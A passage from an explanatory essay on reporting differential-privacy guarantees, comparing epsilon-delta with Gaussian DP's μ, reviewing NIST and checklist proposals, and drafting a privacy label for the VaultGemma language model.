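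The department also treats accuracy too narrowly. Suppose a county has 12 brewery employees. If an agency publishes "10 to 49", the statement is true, and if it adds noise and publishes 13, the figure is false. But someone who wants to open a brewery learns far more from the 13, provided the agency also states how large the noise usually is. Accuracy alone cannot explain why the order favors rounding over noise, since rounding 12 to 10 produces a larger error than publishing 13.

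Hart also reports a better argument for coarsening, which is that users can see when a figure is a range or is missing. This was an advantage over swapping, because the Bureau kept the details of its swapping secret. It is a weaker argument against DP, because an agency can publish exactly how it generated the noise without weakening the guarantee.

The order therefore reflects a legitimate choice of priorities but a mistaken idea of what that choice will achieve. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), a guide by an association of data users, predicts that the result will be less privacy, less usable data, or both. Researchers will know the extent of each loss only after they have studied the new tables and tried to attack them.

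### What a developer should report

In their 2023 guide, Ponomareva and colleagues propose a checklist for anyone who publishes a DP model. It asks for:

1. The setting, in particular whether people have to trust the developer with their raw data.
2. What the guarantee covers: one training run or also the earlier runs used to choose settings, and only the finished model or also its intermediate versions.
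3. The privacy unit, and how one unit may differ between neighbouring datasets.
4. The method of adding up privacy losses, its assumptions, and whether the training met them.
5. Epsilon and delta, and if possible the code.

The checklist would prevent the first misreading and expose several technical faults, such as a proof that assumes random batches when the developer shuffled the data. It is less helpful for text. A developer could answer the third item with "one example, add-or-remove" and leave readers to guess whether an example is a sentence or a book. It also has no item for how often the data contain repeats, or for people who appear in other people's records.

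The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) completed its guidelines for evaluating DP claims, Special Publication 800-226, in March 2025. They arrange the questions as a pyramid in which each level depends on those below it. Epsilon and the privacy unit are at the top. The lower levels cover whether the software implements the method correctly, who has access to the raw data, and how the organisation collected that data. An evaluator who finds a small epsilon should therefore check the lower levels too, since the proof offers no protection if someone steals a copy of the raw data.

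In discussing the unit of privacy, NIST distinguishes protection for a user from protection for a single event, such as one purchase, and warns that event-level protection can be much weaker for someone with many events. An evaluator needs to know little more than this about a shop's records, but for text, protecting the user is only part of the answer, as Priya's case shows.

Neither document is aimed at the public, who will mostly see a sentence or two. Short statements can still be accurate:

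| Easy to misread | Harder to misread |
|---|---|
| "Trained with ε = 2" | "Epsilon of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens" |
| "Protects every individual" | "Limits what the model learns from any one sequence. Your details may appear in several." |
| "Anonymous, because we used differential privacy" | "We used differential privacy for single sequences and tested whether people could extract personal data. Here are the results." |
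| "We have erased you from our model" | "We retrained the model without the three posts from your account. Texts by other people may still mention you." |
| "Certified robust" | "Replacing words with synonyms from this list cannot change the result for this text. Other rewording can." |

The better versions are longer, and companies have little commercial reason to use them. They would be easier to require than to recommend.

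### A more accurate number than epsilon

Another proposal is to replace epsilon and delta. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* that a single pair of values describes a training run poorly. Every run with normally distributed noise satisfies infinitely many pairs, with a smaller epsilon for a larger delta. A reader who sees only one pair has to assume that the others are as weak as that pair allows.

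One way to describe the privacy risk is by how well an attacker can tell whether a certain record was in the training data. In one example, an attacker who wrongly flags 10% of the records that were not in the data can correctly flag at most 61% of those that were. Someone who knew only epsilon and delta would have to assume the attacker could correctly flag up to 99.95%.

Readers can also rank procedures wrongly if they compare only one pair of epsilon and delta for each. Kulynych's guest post on Desfontaines's blog, *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!*, gives the example of two procedures that add normally distributed noise. One has an epsilon of 6 at a delta of one in 100,000, and the other has an epsilon of 8 at a delta of one in a billion. The second is more private, despite its larger epsilon.

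Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend Gaussian DP, which has a single parameter, μ. Picture two bell curves of standard width whose centres are μ apart. Someone draws one number from one of the curves, and the attacker has to say which curve it came from. A procedure satisfies μ-Gaussian DP if detecting a record is at least as hard as this. For a false alarm rate α, the detection rate is then at most

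Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + μ)

where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point, as in randomised smoothing. At μ = 0, the detection rate equals the false alarm rate, so the attacker is only guessing. In the example above, μ is about 1.57.

The researchers measure how far such a summary departs from the exact limits on an attacker. For their example of DP-SGD, the error is 0.1% with μ and about 22% with epsilon and delta. Gaussian DP also fits the method that the Census Bureau used in 2020. Kulynych notes that Gaussian DP does not suit every procedure. It describes the coin-flipping survey on drug use poorly, for example, so developers should check the fit before they report μ.

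VaultGemma shows both the benefit and the limit of this proposal. If its privacy loss has the Gaussian shape, which is likely for DP-SGD but which outsiders cannot check, its epsilon and delta correspond to a μ of about 0.33. For k sequences together, μ is multiplied by k. With false alarms in 10% of cases, the highest possible detection rates are:

| Sequences with the same text | From epsilon and delta | From μ |
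|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 17% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 39% |
| 7 | over 99.99% | 85% |
| 20 | no limit | over 99.99% |

For a sequence that appears once, the protection is much better than epsilon suggests. An attacker who correctly flags 17% of the records in the dataset, and wrongly flags 10% of those outside it, has learned very little. At seven copies the attack works well, and at twenty it hardly ever fails. Someone who reads only "μ = 0.33" would not know which of these cases applies to them. Gomez and colleagues leave the relation between neighbouring datasets "arbitrary", as a general theory should, so μ, like epsilon, should be reported with the unit it protects.

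### Is epsilon the real problem?

Cyffers considers it unfair when critics complain, as they often do, that nobody knows which epsilon is safe, because privacy itself is hard to reason about. People are poor judges of small changes in probability and of how easily someone could identify them from a few harmless details, so any sound measure of privacy would be hard to interpret. Most people also could not say how accurate a medical test needs to be, yet nobody proposes to stop measuring accuracy. Cyffers worries that the complaint drives organisations towards methods without any guarantee, such as removing names.

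The paper also illustrates why an epsilon that looks reckless for one question can be reasonable for another. In the drug survey, where people answer yes or no, each answer is true with probability 75%, and epsilon is about 1.1. Now suppose people choose one of 3,790 emoji, and a program reports either their choice or a random other one. With the same epsilon, the program would report the true emoji less than 0.1% of the time. To report it 75% of the time, as in the survey, the program would need an epsilon of about 9.3.

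This defence of DP is largely convincing. The alternatives that Cyffers criticises face the same hard questions but make them harder to see. Cyffers is also right that researchers who compete for a low epsilon take shortcuts, such as first training on "public" data that overlap with the private data.

For text, however, the argument does not go far enough, because a developer can also lower epsilon by dividing documents into smaller records, without protecting anyone better. Experts could agree on a perfect scale for epsilon and still not notice this. Cyffers discusses contextual integrity and accepts that no measure of privacy, including DP, can fully capture who may learn what from whom, so a developer who reports epsilon also has to explain what unit it applies to. For a language model, choosing and stating that unit matters more than setting epsilon.

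### A short label for VaultGemma

A label for a text model could fit on half a page. It needs the unit, the steps that produced it, the treatment of repeated text, the people and data that the guarantee leaves out, and the tests that anyone has run. For VaultGemma, it could read:

| | VaultGemma 1B |
|---|---|
| Guarantee | Epsilon of at most 2.0 and delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, for Google's original training run |
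| Unit | One sequence of 1,024 tokens. This can be part of a document or several short documents. It is not a person or a user. |
| How it was built | Google filtered web pages, code and scientific articles, sampled some documents up to seven times, and packed the result into sequences. The guarantee starts after these steps. |
| Repeated text | Each copy counts as a separate unit. For seven copies, the general bound gives an epsilon of 14. Copies that already existed on the web come on top, and their number is unknown. |
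| Not covered | Anyone whose information appears in many sequences, including people whom others write about. Information that the filtering reveals. Any data that someone later uses to fine-tune the model. |
| Tests | Google found no memorized text in about a million random samples. Diwan and colleagues found that the model completed 7.6% of 14,460 passages chosen because they occur often on the web. |
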